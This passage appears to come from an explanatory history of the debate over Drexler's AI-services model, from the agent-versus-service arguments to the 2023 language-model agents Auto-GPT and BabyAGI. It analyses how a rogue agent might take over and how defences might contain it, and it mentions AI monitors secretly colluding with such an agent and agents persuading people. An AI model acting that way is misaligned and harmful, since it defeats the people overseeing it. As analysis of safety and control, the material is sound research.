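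He added that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs. If services also turn out to need the same faculties, it would be cheaper to build those faculties once, in a single system that picks up new tasks quickly without retraining.

Shah came to a similar view from the recent history of the field. End-to-end training had beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be starting to do so in robotics. Shah therefore expected a unified agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one. Shah still expected services to come first, because structured methods work sooner and with less computing power.

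In emails that Shah published, Drexler replied that the widespread intuition in favour of agents was wrong. He argued that agents seem more integrated and flexible because people imagine the mechanism hidden in an opaque box and forget that it still has to work. Shah agreed that people picture agents this way, but he still expected integrated systems to replace modular ones, task by task, as data and computing power grew.

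The exchange helped separate two questions that people conflate when they use the word "agent". The first is whether the best systems will consist of parts that people can understand. The second is whether a system without such parts will pursue long-term goals. Shah disagreed with Drexler on the first, but thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would still specialise in bounded tasks and would not search for long-term plans. He remained worried that training might produce a system with an unintended goal-seeking process inside it.

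A commenter gave the example of one language model that supports a translator, a keyboard's auto-correction and several text classifiers, and is retrained on the errors of each. Shah pointed out that people would find the shared model harder and harder to interpret. The system would then lack the testable parts Drexler described, but the translator would still stop when it finished the page. The success of end-to-end training is therefore strong evidence against the argument for services based on testability, but only weak evidence that buyers will want general agents.

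Looking back two years later, Shah said that at any given time, structured systems handle the most complex tasks AI can do. With more data and computing, integrated systems take over those tasks, and people find harder ones that again need structure. He expected this to continue until AI reached human level and a little beyond, and didn't claim to know what would happen after that. If he is right, the two kinds of system will coexist for a long time. Neither side had much direct evidence about the disputed cases, such as running a company for ten years, which lack the plentiful examples and quick feedback available in vision and translation.

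### Who can dismiss the executive

Ngo's other argument concerns the people in charge. In his story, a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, so the pressure to hand over decisions comes from efficiency, even if no engineer prefers to build agents. Drexler takes a president's agreement with an adviser nineteen times out of twenty as evidence that handing over decisions would gain little, but an impatient shareholder could take the same level of agreement as evidence that the company is paying an executive a large salary just to approve the advice.

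Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, "perhaps because they have lost the trust of other, more powerful human decision makers". That exception fits this case, because a chief executive has a board. A head of government may have nobody above them, so Drexler's prediction is more convincing for states than for companies. If the board dismisses the executive and keeps the power to choose among strategies, humans are still in control, one level up. The system becomes a general agent when the board also stops choosing and tells it to go on making money.

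Alexander's *Book Review* expressed a simpler version of the doubt. He pictured AI of the current kind studying past attempts to make paperclips and giving its plans to a human, who reviews them and makes paperclips 10 percent more effectively. An agent of the kind Bostrom describes would do far better, and Alexander took this gap as a sign that there would eventually be pressure to build one. He noted that Drexler disagreed and added, "I don't understand why". The most likely reason is that Drexler would reject the comparison. In his model, the agent would compete with a world full of superintelligent-level services for invention and strategy, and its lead over them might be small or nonexistent.

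Alexander had more specific doubts. One was that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have so few past cases that a system would need something like common sense drawn from many fields. Alexander reports that Drexler accepts that people will want systems that have such broad knowledge and learn as they go, but maintains that these systems can still be services. Alexander also wondered, as Branwen had, whether a mind that chooses what to attend to will eventually outperform one that doesn't.

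Alexander's remaining doubt is a stronger objection to Drexler's reply. The best way to produce a good general reasoner might be to train it in simulated worlds, much as evolution produced people, and agent-like drives might come with the reasoning. Designers might not mind, or might not notice. They would then get a general agent while trying to make a reasoner, even if nobody saw value in a general agent. Drexler agrees that learning of this kind brings unique risks, but denies that human-like skills imply human-like goals. Alexander reached no firm conclusion.

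### Soares's criticism and the open agency

In 2022 Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), turned this worry into a general objection to services in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argued that if someone splits AI into services, either the services will fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole problem of alignment, which is getting a capable AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He also expected undivided systems to gain abilities so fast that they would end the world before people using narrow services could prevent it.

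Both claims rest on Soares's expectation of a sudden transition, after which a system's abilities extend to many new fields but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. Someone who expects slower and more even progress has much less reason to think that one service must hold all the danger. Soares presented the post as a summary of his views and said he was not giving full arguments for them. If he is right, though, Drexler's point about incentives hardly matters, because a careful customer who wanted only a service could still receive something dangerous.

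Some months later Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, described a design that no longer depends on keeping each part narrow. Language models had shown that one general system could do many jobs, and he now divided the work by role. Suppose a company wants to build a factory:

1. Several generative models receive the goal and the budget as a prompt and produce a variety of plans, most of which the company will throw away.
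2. Other models, independent of the planners, compare the plans and criticise them, and people use the criticism to choose.
3. Various task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget.
4. Separate monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Drexler stresses that a division of labour does not imply a division of competence. A large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of these roles. This partly answers Soares. One component may well contain the heart of intelligence, but if it only writes plans, it can't carry them out itself. It also has to describe each plan in a form that other systems can read, and Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. A planner with bad aims could still write a harmful plan that looks good, so the design relies on critics that don't share the planner's aims or blind spots. Drexler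 claims only that the separation makes imperfect alignment methods more effective and their failures less catastrophic.

Readers objected that an open agency might be too slow and expensive for much of the work people want from AI. One defender guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware as a single system, and thought the extra expense worthwhile wherever users have to answer for the harm they cause. A company planning a $500 million factory would barely notice if its computing bill rose from $10,000 to $200,000. A company that answers a billion short questions a day could not afford a twentyfold increase, but it also has little use for an agent with open-ended goals. The more worrying case is a customer who has an ambitious goal and does not expect to be held responsible for harm.

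Drexler did not claim that the new design would remove such customers. He wrote that any account of the threats must include dangerous agents, whether they act alone or under human direction. He added that making their goals impossible to achieve might require a degree of human coordination that is hard to reach.

### A pizza company that grows too large

McCluskey tried to settle the matter in 2022 because he found himself agreeing with both sides. Drexler had persuaded him that human-level services would arrive well before AGI with broad goals. But whenever he read the critics, he sympathised with their belief that developers would want agents at around the same time.

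He imagined founding a company, Peter's Paleo Pizza, and trying to keep it from developing dangerously broad goals. At first he makes every decision and tells the cooks to follow his recipe exactly. He can run a few hundred people this way, though it takes up most of his attention. With thousands of employees, he has to let them decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health. He can still limit long-term development to a few percent of the company's resources, which he thinks would stop the company from improving itself explosively. But the company now fits the term "service" only loosely.

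To go further, McCluskey gives up managing and invests in many companies, rewarding those that promise the highest future profits. He no longer closely watches their research spending. This breaks the limits that Drexler wants to place on AI services, although every step was sensible and McCluskey never wanted an uncontrolled company. He concluded that the burden of supervision will tempt people to give AI broader goals, and he took the analogy as weak evidence that they will put off the risky steps until AI is already superhuman.

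McCluskey was more hopeful about high-frequency trading, Branwen's main example of work in which humans are too slow. He listed methods that were safer than telling an AI to maximise returns over many years, and he expected that they would usually earn as much. People and AI could do all the learning and make the strategic decisions together before trading starts. The trading system could respond only to patterns in numbers, without being trained on anything that connects them to the outside world. Or it could aim only to predict the next number correctly. A separate process would improve the system between versions. Branwen had written that traders want a money pump. McCluskey replied that he would not want a human-level AI to choose one for him, because it probably couldn't tell a scheme that fails gracefully from one that collapses like Bernie Madoff's fraud. He admitted that he would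 likely have chosen a dangerous money pump himself when he had less experience.

That admission weakens the example as an answer to the objection. McCluskey shows that a well-informed trader has little to gain from the riskier system, but many traders are inexperienced, and some learn only by losing money.

He was also cautious about how long services would stay competitive. He argued against Ngo that parts people can understand are sometimes an advantage, because they are easier to repair and build on, but he would not bet that this would be enough. He took the decline of human-computer teams in chess as a sign that services are a stopgap that buys time. He estimated that human-level services would come months to a decade before human-level AGI became broadly agent-like.

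The estimate is very wide, and it assumes that the leading developers behave fairly responsibly. McCluskey also mostly accepted a suggestion that intelligence is the hard part of building AI, while making it act as an agent is closer to writing the right instructions. This supports Drexler's view that great intelligence can exist without agency, but it also means that the delay depends largely on people choosing not to take an easy step. Shah had offered a technical reason for a delay: existing methods all produced systems that optimise over a limited period. If that obstacle disappears, the delay will depend entirely on people's restraint.

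### What a rogue project could afford

The motive premise requires only one willing builder, so weak incentives for nearly everyone else cannot refute it. Those incentives may still limit how much that builder can spend.

A commenter under Shah's summary pointed out that money and researchers' time spent on bounded services can't also go to unbounded agents. If general agents offer no profit, investors will not finance them, and anyone who builds one out of enthusiasm or malice will have a smaller budget.

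As a rough illustration, suppose a leading system costs $1 billion to train, a group of enthusiasts has $10 million, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The group has to wait until the cost has fallen a hundredfold, which takes log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years, and by then the leaders will have more capable systems. If costs fall tenfold each year, the wait is only two years.

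The delay disappears if the group doesn't have to train anything. Dai's agent connected two existing services, a planner and an executor. If a strong planner rents for $50 an hour, $10 million buys 200,000 hours. The reply is therefore much more reassuring if a dangerous agent has to be trained as a whole than if anyone can assemble one from parts.

This is also a problem for the critics, because if Ngo and Shah are right that unified training gives the best results, the most dangerous agents will be too expensive for hobbyists. If assembled agents are good enough, hobbyists can afford them, but so can everyone else, and a hobbyist's agent will have no special advantage over the services around it. The critics' strongest case is therefore an actor with both the money and the motive to build a unified agent, such as a company that believes one would beat its competitors' services.

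Such a company could build a general agent even if it were wrong about the advantage. Ngo suspected that researchers would favour agents over an equally good alternative because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Drexler also concedes that people have long aspired to build AGI, and this aspiration is unlikely to be confined to amateurs. If the people who run the best-funded laboratories share it, weak commercial incentives will do little to limit the project's resources.

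## 2019: The reply that services could contain a rogue agent

Even if the incentives to build a general agent were weak, some people would still want one, and a few of them may run well-funded laboratories. Drexler's second reply is that services could contain a rogue agent even if someone builds one. Whether they could depends on how good the defences are and how much time people have to build them.

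### An agent that arrives second

Drexler expects that by the time anyone switches on a superintelligent-level agent, other people will have AI planners, engineers and analysts of the same standard working for them. An agent that could improve itself would have to be good at AI research, and developers who had AI that good at research could use it to build other things first. In the usual story of an AI takeover, by contrast, people face a superintelligent agent with nothing comparable on their own side.

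More exactly, he writes that such services "will (or readily could)" come first. "Will" is a prediction, but "readily could" means only that people would have the option. The difference matters because services can't stop a rogue agent unless someone has built them and turned them to defence.

Services would help attackers as well as defenders, because they would make AGI agents easier to build and could strengthen criminals and hostile states. Services that call on one another might also begin to act like an agent although nobody designed them to, so defenders cannot assume that the danger will come from a project they can recognise.

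Drexler argues that services could also help defend against these risks. They could monitor other AI systems, analyse their designs and predict which of their actions people would object to. They might also help researchers learn how to make an agent safe before anyone builds one. Shah's summary of Drexler mentions services that would look for long-term planning inside other systems. *Book Review* describes how services could respond in an emergency. Anomaly detectors would notice that an agent was causing trouble, strategic planners would work out how to get rid of it, and military research systems would design weapons to fight it.

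### A great capability and a monopoly on it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might have: amplifying its own intelligence, economic production, developing technology, planning strategy, hacking and manipulating people. He defines an agent as having one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time.

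Drexler thinks readers forget that condition. He uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. A superintelligent system would certainly have supercapabilities, but it would have superpowers only if nobody else had similar abilities.

Suppose an AI intruder can find a flaw in almost any program that people were using in 2019. If banks and power companies have never had a system with that ability, the intruder can probably break into any of their computers. If they have spent a year using equally good systems to find and repair flaws, the same intruder has far fewer flaws to exploit.

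Drexler expects the world's AI as a whole to be more powerful than any single system. The same design that produces one powerful agent can be used to run many, with different training and for different owners. But he accepts that automated AI research could put the first developer far ahead of the second, and that the leader could then gain a decisive advantage.

The capability gap between developers depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lead. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the next. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable, and the same six-month lead, which hardly matters at the slower pace, could amount to a monopoly.

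An agent can also do great harm without a monopoly. Bostrom's threshold concerns an agent that could dominate everybody else. An agent with a thousandth of the world's AI capability could not outproduce or outplan the rest, but it might still release a pathogen, if launching such an attack is much easier than stopping it. The distinction between capability and monopoly therefore makes a takeover look less likely, but it does little about lesser catastrophes, against which Drexler has to rely on the defences themselves.

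### Rehearsing attacks and building early

He describes the defences in section 32 of the report, "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability". They are meant to ensure physical safety whatever hostile or unaligned actors want, so they do not require anyone to solve the problem of giving an agent good goals. He proposes four measures: simulated contests between attackers and defenders, early deployment of security services, physical surveillance and physical enforcement.

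In the contests, a red team of superintelligent-level systems devises attacks and a blue team devises defences. Armies and computer security firms already run such exercises. Drexler adds two biases to the simulation, making its physics favour the attackers and giving the defenders far greater resources.

Suppose the blue team has to protect a region's power stations. The simulation might give the attackers drones that never break down and a perfect map of the grid, and give the defenders a hundred times as many drones. If the defenders win easily, the blue team learns that numbers can make up for worse technology, and it has a margin of safety in case it has underestimated what an attacker could invent. The result is useful only if the real defenders can have a hundredfold advantage too. Drexler thinks they can, because they would build up their forces before there was an opponent to interfere,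 which he calls "unopposed preparation".

The red team would not test attacks it didn't think of. Drexler acknowledges this and says that a thorough search would require something close to "technological completion", at least on paper. This is Bostrom's term for a state in which people have developed every technology they could. Even roughly approximating it would take a huge amount of design work. Superintelligent-level engineers might finish it quickly, but Drexler gives no estimate, and a shorter search would leave gaps of unknown size.

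Early deployment means building the winning designs before any agent has to be contained, with more equipment and computing power than the contests showed were needed. Drexler connects this to another of Bostrom's ideas, differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

Some of the protective technology already existed in 2019. Drexler cites seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its developers have a mathematical proof that it works as specified, and Drexler describes such guarantees as "unhackable". The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not cover an employee who gives away a password. Bostrom's list includes manipulating people as well as hacking. Drexler's four measures mostly concern physical threats, so they barely address an agent that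 achieves its goals by persuading people.

The defenders would also have to trust their own AI. If their planners and monitors secretly cooperated with the rogue agent, a hundredfold advantage in resources would not help them. Drexler argues that people can prevent such collusion by using many different systems that compete with and check one another. If all of a developer's best systems are untrustworthy, he suggests going back to early saved versions and repeating the development while pushing the systems to be as compact as possible, which should remove knowledge and goals that the task doesn't need. That may work, but the defenders may not have enough time to start again.

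### Watching for threats and stopping them

Drexler uses "surveillance" to mean collecting enough information to put a reliable upper limit on what untrustworthy actors could physically do. Inspectors could do this without understanding what an agent was planning. For example, they could rule out a computer that needs 50 megawatts in a building that draws 5, or the production of 100 tonnes of weapons in a workshop that has received 2 tonnes of steel.

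Limits of this kind work well against threats that require large amounts of resources, but badly against an engineered virus, which might need only a small laboratory, or an agent that rents computers under many different names. Drexler wants the limits to be reliable without being excessively conservative. That may be impossible for a small and deadly threat, because a limit low enough to be safe would also stop much ordinary research.

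Surveillance on this scale would also alarm many people because it threatens privacy. To reduce this conflict, Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposes systems that search for particular threats, such as bioterrorism or rogue AI, and release only relevant information, instead of giving an agency access to everything. The tools include redacting records and limiting which questions officials may ask and how often. This could make surveillance more acceptable, but a filter that hides irrelevant information might also hide the first signs of an unfamiliar threat.

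The remaining measure is enforcement. Once defenders know roughly what an actor could do, they use enough force or restriction to prevent the worst of it. Drexler admits that crude security might require severe interventions or tight limits on everyone's resources, but he hopes better design would allow milder measures.

He writes that some agents might deserve moral consideration as persons, and that strong security could allow people to live alongside them under ordinary law, without enslaving them or forbidding anyone to create them. He therefore does not assume that the defenders must destroy every agent they find. Containment would resemble the way a state treats a citizen with alarming opinions, who stays free until they pose a threat to somebody.

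A commenter under Shah's summary doubted that an "AI police" made of services would match a police force of agents, and Dai agreed, since a service is limited by definition. Shah answered that monitoring people for broken rules is a bounded task that people were already automating. Dai then asked about threats that slip past the monitors, which somebody would have to pursue. Shah admitted that the answer was less clear there, but he hoped that people could break policing into small tasks, none of which looked like the work of an agent. Dai mentioned the alternative that Drexler relies on, that defenders with enough time to prepare could make even bounded defences stronger than any agent they might face.

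### What Drexler leaves open

Drexler calls his account of these measures "only an abstract sketch" and says it is not a map of the road or of the destination. He sets aside what people will want, fear and believe while they build the defences. He gives no schedule, cost or probability of success. He concludes that a well-prepared world "need not" be vulnerable and that suitable preparation "could" avoid a takeover, which are much weaker claims than saying that preparation will avoid one.

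The questions he lists at the end are mostly political. He asks what legal and constitutional order the security services would uphold, and whether the interests of powerful, cautious actors would align well enough to bring about such a world. He also describes the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive weapons look offensive to its neighbours and provoke them to arm. He wants "genuinely defensive" systems to avoid this, but a government might not believe that a neighbour's hundredfold advantage in drones was only for defence.

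Some writers hope instead that a single superintelligent agent with good values will take control of the world. Drexler objects on similar grounds, arguing that nobody can define human values in a way that most people would accept, that nobody would trust such a system, and that an attempt to take control would provoke powerful actors to strike first. The last objection could also apply to his own defences if one country or company built them alone.

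### Wei Dai asks where the time comes from

Dai's objection to section 32 came before these political questions. Drexler argues that services *can* arrive before agents, but Dai pointed out that the plan requires them to arrive well before. Once superintelligent-level services existed, somebody could immediately connect a few of them into an agent or use them to design one. The agent would then appear almost as soon as the services did, and nobody would have had time to prepare without an agent opposing them.

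This was also why Dai thought people might hurry. An agent built before the defences are ready could be worth having even if services can do all the same work.

Shah first addressed the motive. He guessed that Drexler would think an agent would not be far enough ahead of the services around it to take over. People might attempt a takeover with services alone, and Shah thought they might succeed. He read section 32 as an argument about accidents with agents and considered malicious use of services a different problem.

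Dai found this hard to reconcile with the section. If an agent were hardly stronger than a criminal gang or an army with services, Drexler could have said that ordinary policing and military defence would handle it, but he describes special preparations at length. Dai concluded that Drexler must be counting on a delay between services and agents, probably because he thinks AGI agents require conceptual breakthroughs. Dai asked whether Shah could see why those breakthroughs would be needed.

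Shah doubted that he could ever confidently say yes. He suggested that the early chapters of the report contain Drexler's main model, while later ones respond to particular critics. Many people, including Shah, had kept telling Drexler that unified agents would outperform services, and section 32 responded to them. This reading makes sense of the report, but it also raises the standard for the defences. If they are a fallback in case the critics are right, they have to work against agents that are stronger than services.

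Shah's technical reason for expecting a delay was that existing training methods produced only systems that optimise over a limited period. He added that joining services together would not obviously produce long-range planning. He imagined one service that thinks for an hour to make a plan and another that carries out the next step. Each is bounded, and together they could tackle almost anything, but Shah thought that the pair would have no tendency to protect itself or gather resources. The only concrete way he could imagine to create a long-range planner was to train a system by trial and error in a very complex environment where only long-range planning succeeded.

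Dai first answered that researchers in 2019 did not know how to do many of the other things that CAIS requires, so there was no evident reason why this breakthrough should come last. Dai's second answer was that Drexler's own report describes services that advise on long-term strategy. Dai used the example of a plan to cure cancer to show that limiting such a planner to an hour's work would not limit the plan's later effects.

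Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing" about the pair. He had only a few tentative reasons for expecting dangerous subgoals to be easier to handle in a plan than in the service that wrote it. A user could ask for a sensible reading of the request instead of a literal one, and a written plan is easier to inspect than the inside of an agent. If such precautions were easy to take, he thought, they might become normal practice, and a builder in a hurry would gain little by skipping them.

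Dai asked whether the delay was an important point that Drexler had failed to argue convincingly. Shah agreed that it was important and that the arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone, but he thought Drexler had given some, and he listed the sections that contained them. Dai replied that in nearly all of those sections Drexler argues that agents will not come *earlier* than services, which doesn't show that they will come much later. In one section Drexler does say that an agent is more complex because its maker has to integrate everything into a single system. Dai could not see why that would add much difficulty, since someone could connect a planner to an executor.

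Shah replied that the connected pair is not an AGI agent in Drexler's sense, but admitted that the difference "does not clearly solve any major problem". That is a large concession, because the defenders would have to contain a dangerous assembly whether or not it counted as an AGI agent.

Dai makes the stronger argument about Drexler's text, which never establishes the delay that the plan needs. But Shah's point about training is a reason to expect a delay, and Dai accepted that long-range planning might be among the last services to arrive. The same obstacle would also slow the defenders, because their contests between red and blue teams need good strategic planners.

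Dai also suggested that the services most important for safety may be among the most advanced, which depend on many simpler services, and that it would be hard to restrict access to the simpler ones. Shah agreed. The parts of a dangerous agent could then be on sale before the services people need to defend against it.

### The timing condition

The dispute is about three lengths of time. The preparation window runs from the arrival of services strong enough to build defences to the arrival of a dangerous general agent. The growth time is how long the agent then needs to gather enough power to do the feared harm. The building time is how long defenders need to get their defences working after the services arrive.

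The agent is ready to do its harm when the window and the growth time have both passed. The defenders are in time if

preparation window + growth time > building time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the window is 6 months, the growth time 12 months and the building time 24 months. The agent is then ready at month 18 and the defences at month 24, six months too late. The table changes one figure at a time, and its numbers are also invented.

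| Premise | Window | Growth | Building | Agent ready | Defences ready | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 | 12 | 24 | month 18 | month 24 | No |
| Dai: someone assembles an agent at once | 0 | 12 | 24 | month 12 | month 24 | No |
| Dai: the key safety services come after the agent | −6 | 12 | 24 | month 6 | month 24 | No |
| Drexler and Shah: agents need a further breakthrough | 18 | 12 | 24 | month 30 | month 24 | Yes |
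| Drexler, as Shah reads him: agents are little stronger than services | 6 | 24 | 24 | month 30 | month 24 | Yes |
| Soares: abilities grow suddenly | 6 | 1 | 24 | month 7 | month 24 | No |
| Drexler: services and vast resources speed up the defence | 6 | 12 | 12 | month 18 | month 12 | Yes |

Dai's challenge is mainly about the first figure. If growth takes 12 months and building takes 24, the defenders need a window of more than a year. McCluskey's later estimate of months to a decade includes windows too short for the defenders to succeed as well as windows long enough. Researchers can now use the gap between the leading models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as one rough measure of part of the window.

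Drexler doesn't need a long window if a rogue agent would grow slowly or defenders could build quickly. An agent that has to earn money, hire people and build factories in a world full of capable competitors could take years to become a serious threat. And if superintelligent-level engineers can design and build defences in a few months, a short window may be enough. Dai's argument shows that the window might be close to zero, but that doesn't show that containment fails unless the agent also grows faster than the defenders can build.

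Soares's expectation of a sudden jump weakens the reply more. If the agent grows for one month, the defenders have to finish nearly all their work before it exists, which in this example would take more than 23 months.

### Why the three times are not independent

The building time is counted from when the services arrive, but people may start building later. If governments need a year to notice the danger and agree on a plan, the defences in the breakthrough example are ready at month 36 instead of month 24, which is after the agent is ready at month 30. Drexler's "readily could" describes what people would be able to build, and the defences help only if people start early enough.

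Once the agent arrives, it can also interfere with the defenders' preparation. In the same example, with its 18-month window, the defenders have done 18 months of work when the agent appears and have 6 left. If the agent's interference halves their speed, the rest takes 12 months, and they finish at month 30, just as the agent is ready, instead of six months before. Partial defences, however, could slow the agent's growth.

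Faster progress in AI does not change which side wins if it shortens every time equally. Halving all three figures in that example leaves the agent ready at month 15 and the defences at month 12, so the defenders still win, but by three months instead of six. Defences that involve sensors, factories and stockpiles, however, may not speed up as much as software does. If the window and the growth time are halved but the time to build defences falls only from 24 months to 18, the defenders lose by three months. An agent that needs its own factories would be slowed in the same way, so the outcome depends on which side has more physical work to do.

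Defences also differ in how long they take to build. Repairing software might take six months, and preparing for engineered diseases might take two years. An agent that could attack in both ways would choose disease, so the condition depends on the defences that take longest to build. Meeting it means only that the defences are finished in time. Whether they work depends on how well the contests found the attacks that matter.

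A commenter under Shah's summary argued that any safe AI will need a head start, because careful developers have more complicated aims and spend time on human oversight, so their systems improve more slowly than reckless ones. The commenter thought that services might make a head start easier to get, if they do come before agents. Shah said that services would no longer be a stage on the way to agents if researchers discovered a single learning method that was good at everything. In that case, he would expect someone to build an agent for the economic benefits that services had not already captured.

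### The last month in which an attack can succeed

Dai's point about motive also fits the condition. In the starting example, the defences are ready at month 24 and an agent needs 12 months to grow, so an agent launched after month 12 is too late. Anyone who hopes to take over the world this way therefore has a deadline, which becomes clearer when work on the defences is going well.

Suppose someone is able to launch from the first month, and the chance of a launch is 5 percent each month. The chance of at least one launch in the first 12 months is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent. If the approaching deadline raises the monthly chance to 10 percent, the 12-month chance is about 72 percent. Building defences could therefore bring forward the attack they are meant to stop. Building them faster reduces the danger. If the defenders need only 18 months, the deadline falls at month 6, and at 5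 percent a month the chance of a launch by then is about 26 percent.

Shah attributed to Drexler the answer that an agent would be little stronger than the services around it. This would remove both the motive to launch one and the danger of a takeover. If an agent needs 24 months to grow and the defences also take 24 months to complete, no launch after the first day can succeed, so a well-informed actor has no reason to hurry. An actor who wrongly believes that agents grow quickly might launch one anyway. The agent would fail to take over the world, but it could still do a lot of damage before the defences were complete.

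## 2020 to 2023: Language models are turned into agents

Dai's planner connected to an executor was a thought experiment in 2019, but by the spring of 2023 hobbyists were building rough versions of it. They used language models, which developers train to predict how a text continues. By itself, a language model writes a continuation and stops, so it is close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool. It can act only if somebody connects its output to something else.

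### A text predictor at the command line

In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) began to rent out its language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to the model and receive its reply. Most AI systems of the time did one job, but customers could try GPT-3 on almost any task in English without retraining it. Gwern Branwen (2020) explained in *GPT 3* that a user could describe a task or give a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and GPT-3 would usually pick up the pattern.

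One of OpenAI's demonstrations was a "natural language shell", which turns plain English into typed computer commands. The programmer RA80533 posted a copy, *OpenAI natural language shell example*. Its prompt contains six requests, each followed by the right command, such as "List files" followed by `ls -l`. The user's request goes at the end, and GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a command for it. *GPT-3 demos*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, listed this among the things GPT-3 could do without further training, alongside answering questions and turning unstructured text into tables.

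Commands can delete files or send messages. A line or two of ordinary code around the model determines whether a person reads each command before it runs, much as Tallinn had said of Karnofsky's sketch. OpenAI recognised the risk and named keeping a human in the loop as one way to make an application safer. It also considered how open-ended an application was before approving it.

In June 2021 the programmer Sharif Shameem (2021) gave GPT-3 control of a web browser and told it to buy a pair of AirPods. Web pages were too long for one prompt, so his program split them into fragments. For each fragment, GPT-3 received the objective and a list of possible actions, and proposed one. Further prompts compared the proposals in rounds, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. If one prompt can compare eight proposals, 64 fragments take two rounds and 512 take three, so the method can handle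 very long pages. The program reached the right product page but then got sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy.

The design matters more than the failure. Shameem used the same model, with different prompts, to read pages, propose actions and judge those actions.

In 2021 OpenAI announced that Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 also trained on computer code, could interpret simple instructions and carry them out for the user. Later that year the company trained a version of GPT-3 to research its answers with a text-only web browser.

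Others turned language models into agents for fun. *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (George Mandis, December 2022) presented a program that answers questions about the user's computer. It prompts GPT-3 for a script that would find the relevant information, runs whatever GPT-3 returns, and gives the output back to GPT-3 to write the answer. Mandis called running the script "completely reckless" and told readers not to use the program. Karnofsky had thought that no reasonable person would be tempted to let software act on its own advice. Mandis agreed that it was unwise, but was evidently tempted enough to do it in a toy.

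### How a scaffold keeps a model working

Mandis's toy answers one question and stops. To pursue a longer goal, a language model needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. Suppose a user wants a report on the market for waterproof shoes. An early scaffold would work roughly like this:

1. **Goal.** The user types in the goal.
2. **Plan.** The scaffold sends the goal to the model with a request for a list of tasks. The model might reply with "find the leading brands" and "compare their prices".
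3. **Action.** The scaffold takes the first task and sends it to the model, together with any useful notes from earlier steps. If the reply calls for a web search, the scaffold runs the search.
4. **Result.** The scaffold saves what came back, because the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next.
5. **Revised plan.** The scaffold shows the model the result and requests new tasks and a new order of priority. Then it goes back to step 3.

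Each call to the model is a service by Shah's test, since it takes a limited text, uses a limited amount of computing and ends. The loop as a whole can run indefinitely unless the programmer has set it to stop when the list is empty or the money runs out. The scaffold stores the long-term goal in a text file and repeats it to the model at every step, so it avoids, at least in form, the training problem that Shah expected to delay long-range planners.

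### Two chores that became general agents

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the small investment firm Untapped Capital, described his first version of such an agent on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He then cut the program down to its essentials and published it as BabyAGI. *BabyAGI*, a page by the Italian technology company noze, gives the publication date as 3 April. Around the same time, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which could also search the internet, write and run code, and start other agents to handle parts of a task.

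Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* reports that Nakajima wanted to automate his routine of researching companies and technologies, and Richards wanted a daily email of AI news. Nakajima modeled his program on the way he works through a to-do list, saw that it would serve many other purposes, and published it in 105 lines of code so that others could adapt it. Richards built Auto-GPT because he found that existing models struggled with long-term planning. Neither had set out to build a general agent, but both removed the bounds from a bounded service because the result looked more useful. Drexler had warned in 2019 that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and Nakajima and Richards went from services to agents within weeks without any wish to do something dangerous.

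Nakajima's explanation of his program resembles Dai's planner and executor. He told Fast Company Middle East to imagine two copies of ChatGPT, one creating tasks and the other doing them, that keep working "after you press Go". Auto-GPT's published instructions included, as an ordinary use of the program, an agent called Chef-GPT that develops and manages businesses to increase its net worth. That goal is open-ended, much like the one in Drexler's money-making example.

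The idea spread fast. In April, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reported in *On AutoGPT* that Auto-GPT had become the top project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. By 19 April, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski's (2023) *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* included projects from individuals, research from Google and Meta, and a product from OpenAI. Curiosity was clearly one motive, but the companies also expected people to want models that could use tools.

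The agents achieved very little. Mowshowitz first said they had accomplished nothing, then acknowledged that some users found Auto-GPT useful for market research. Otherwise it tended to get distracted, repeat itself or leave work half finished. When the developer Sully Omar had an agent research waterproof shoes, it strayed into researching shoelaces. "They get confused," he told Fast Company Middle East, explaining that agents could not tell when they had already done a step.

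Compounding errors explain much of why these early agents failed. If each step of a job succeeds 95 percent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, a job of 20 steps succeeds only about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure rises to 82 percent. A good agent would notice and correct some of its mistakes, but these agents often did not. Their failure is probably not very reassuring, because a better model can make a useless scaffold useful without any change to the scaffold. The commercial agents that came after 2023 had both better models and better scaffolds.

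Mowshowitz discusses the writer Sarah Constantin, who agreed that a sufficiently powerful agent would threaten humanity but did not regard these programs as steps toward one. She thought a dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that survive changes in how it understands the world. She thought neither would arrive in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s either. Mowshowitz replied that better models of the world would have to include causes, and that years of experiments by people across the internet would probably make the goals robust enough. Constantin's argument concerns how much harm such agents could do, and gives no reason to think that people would stop building them.

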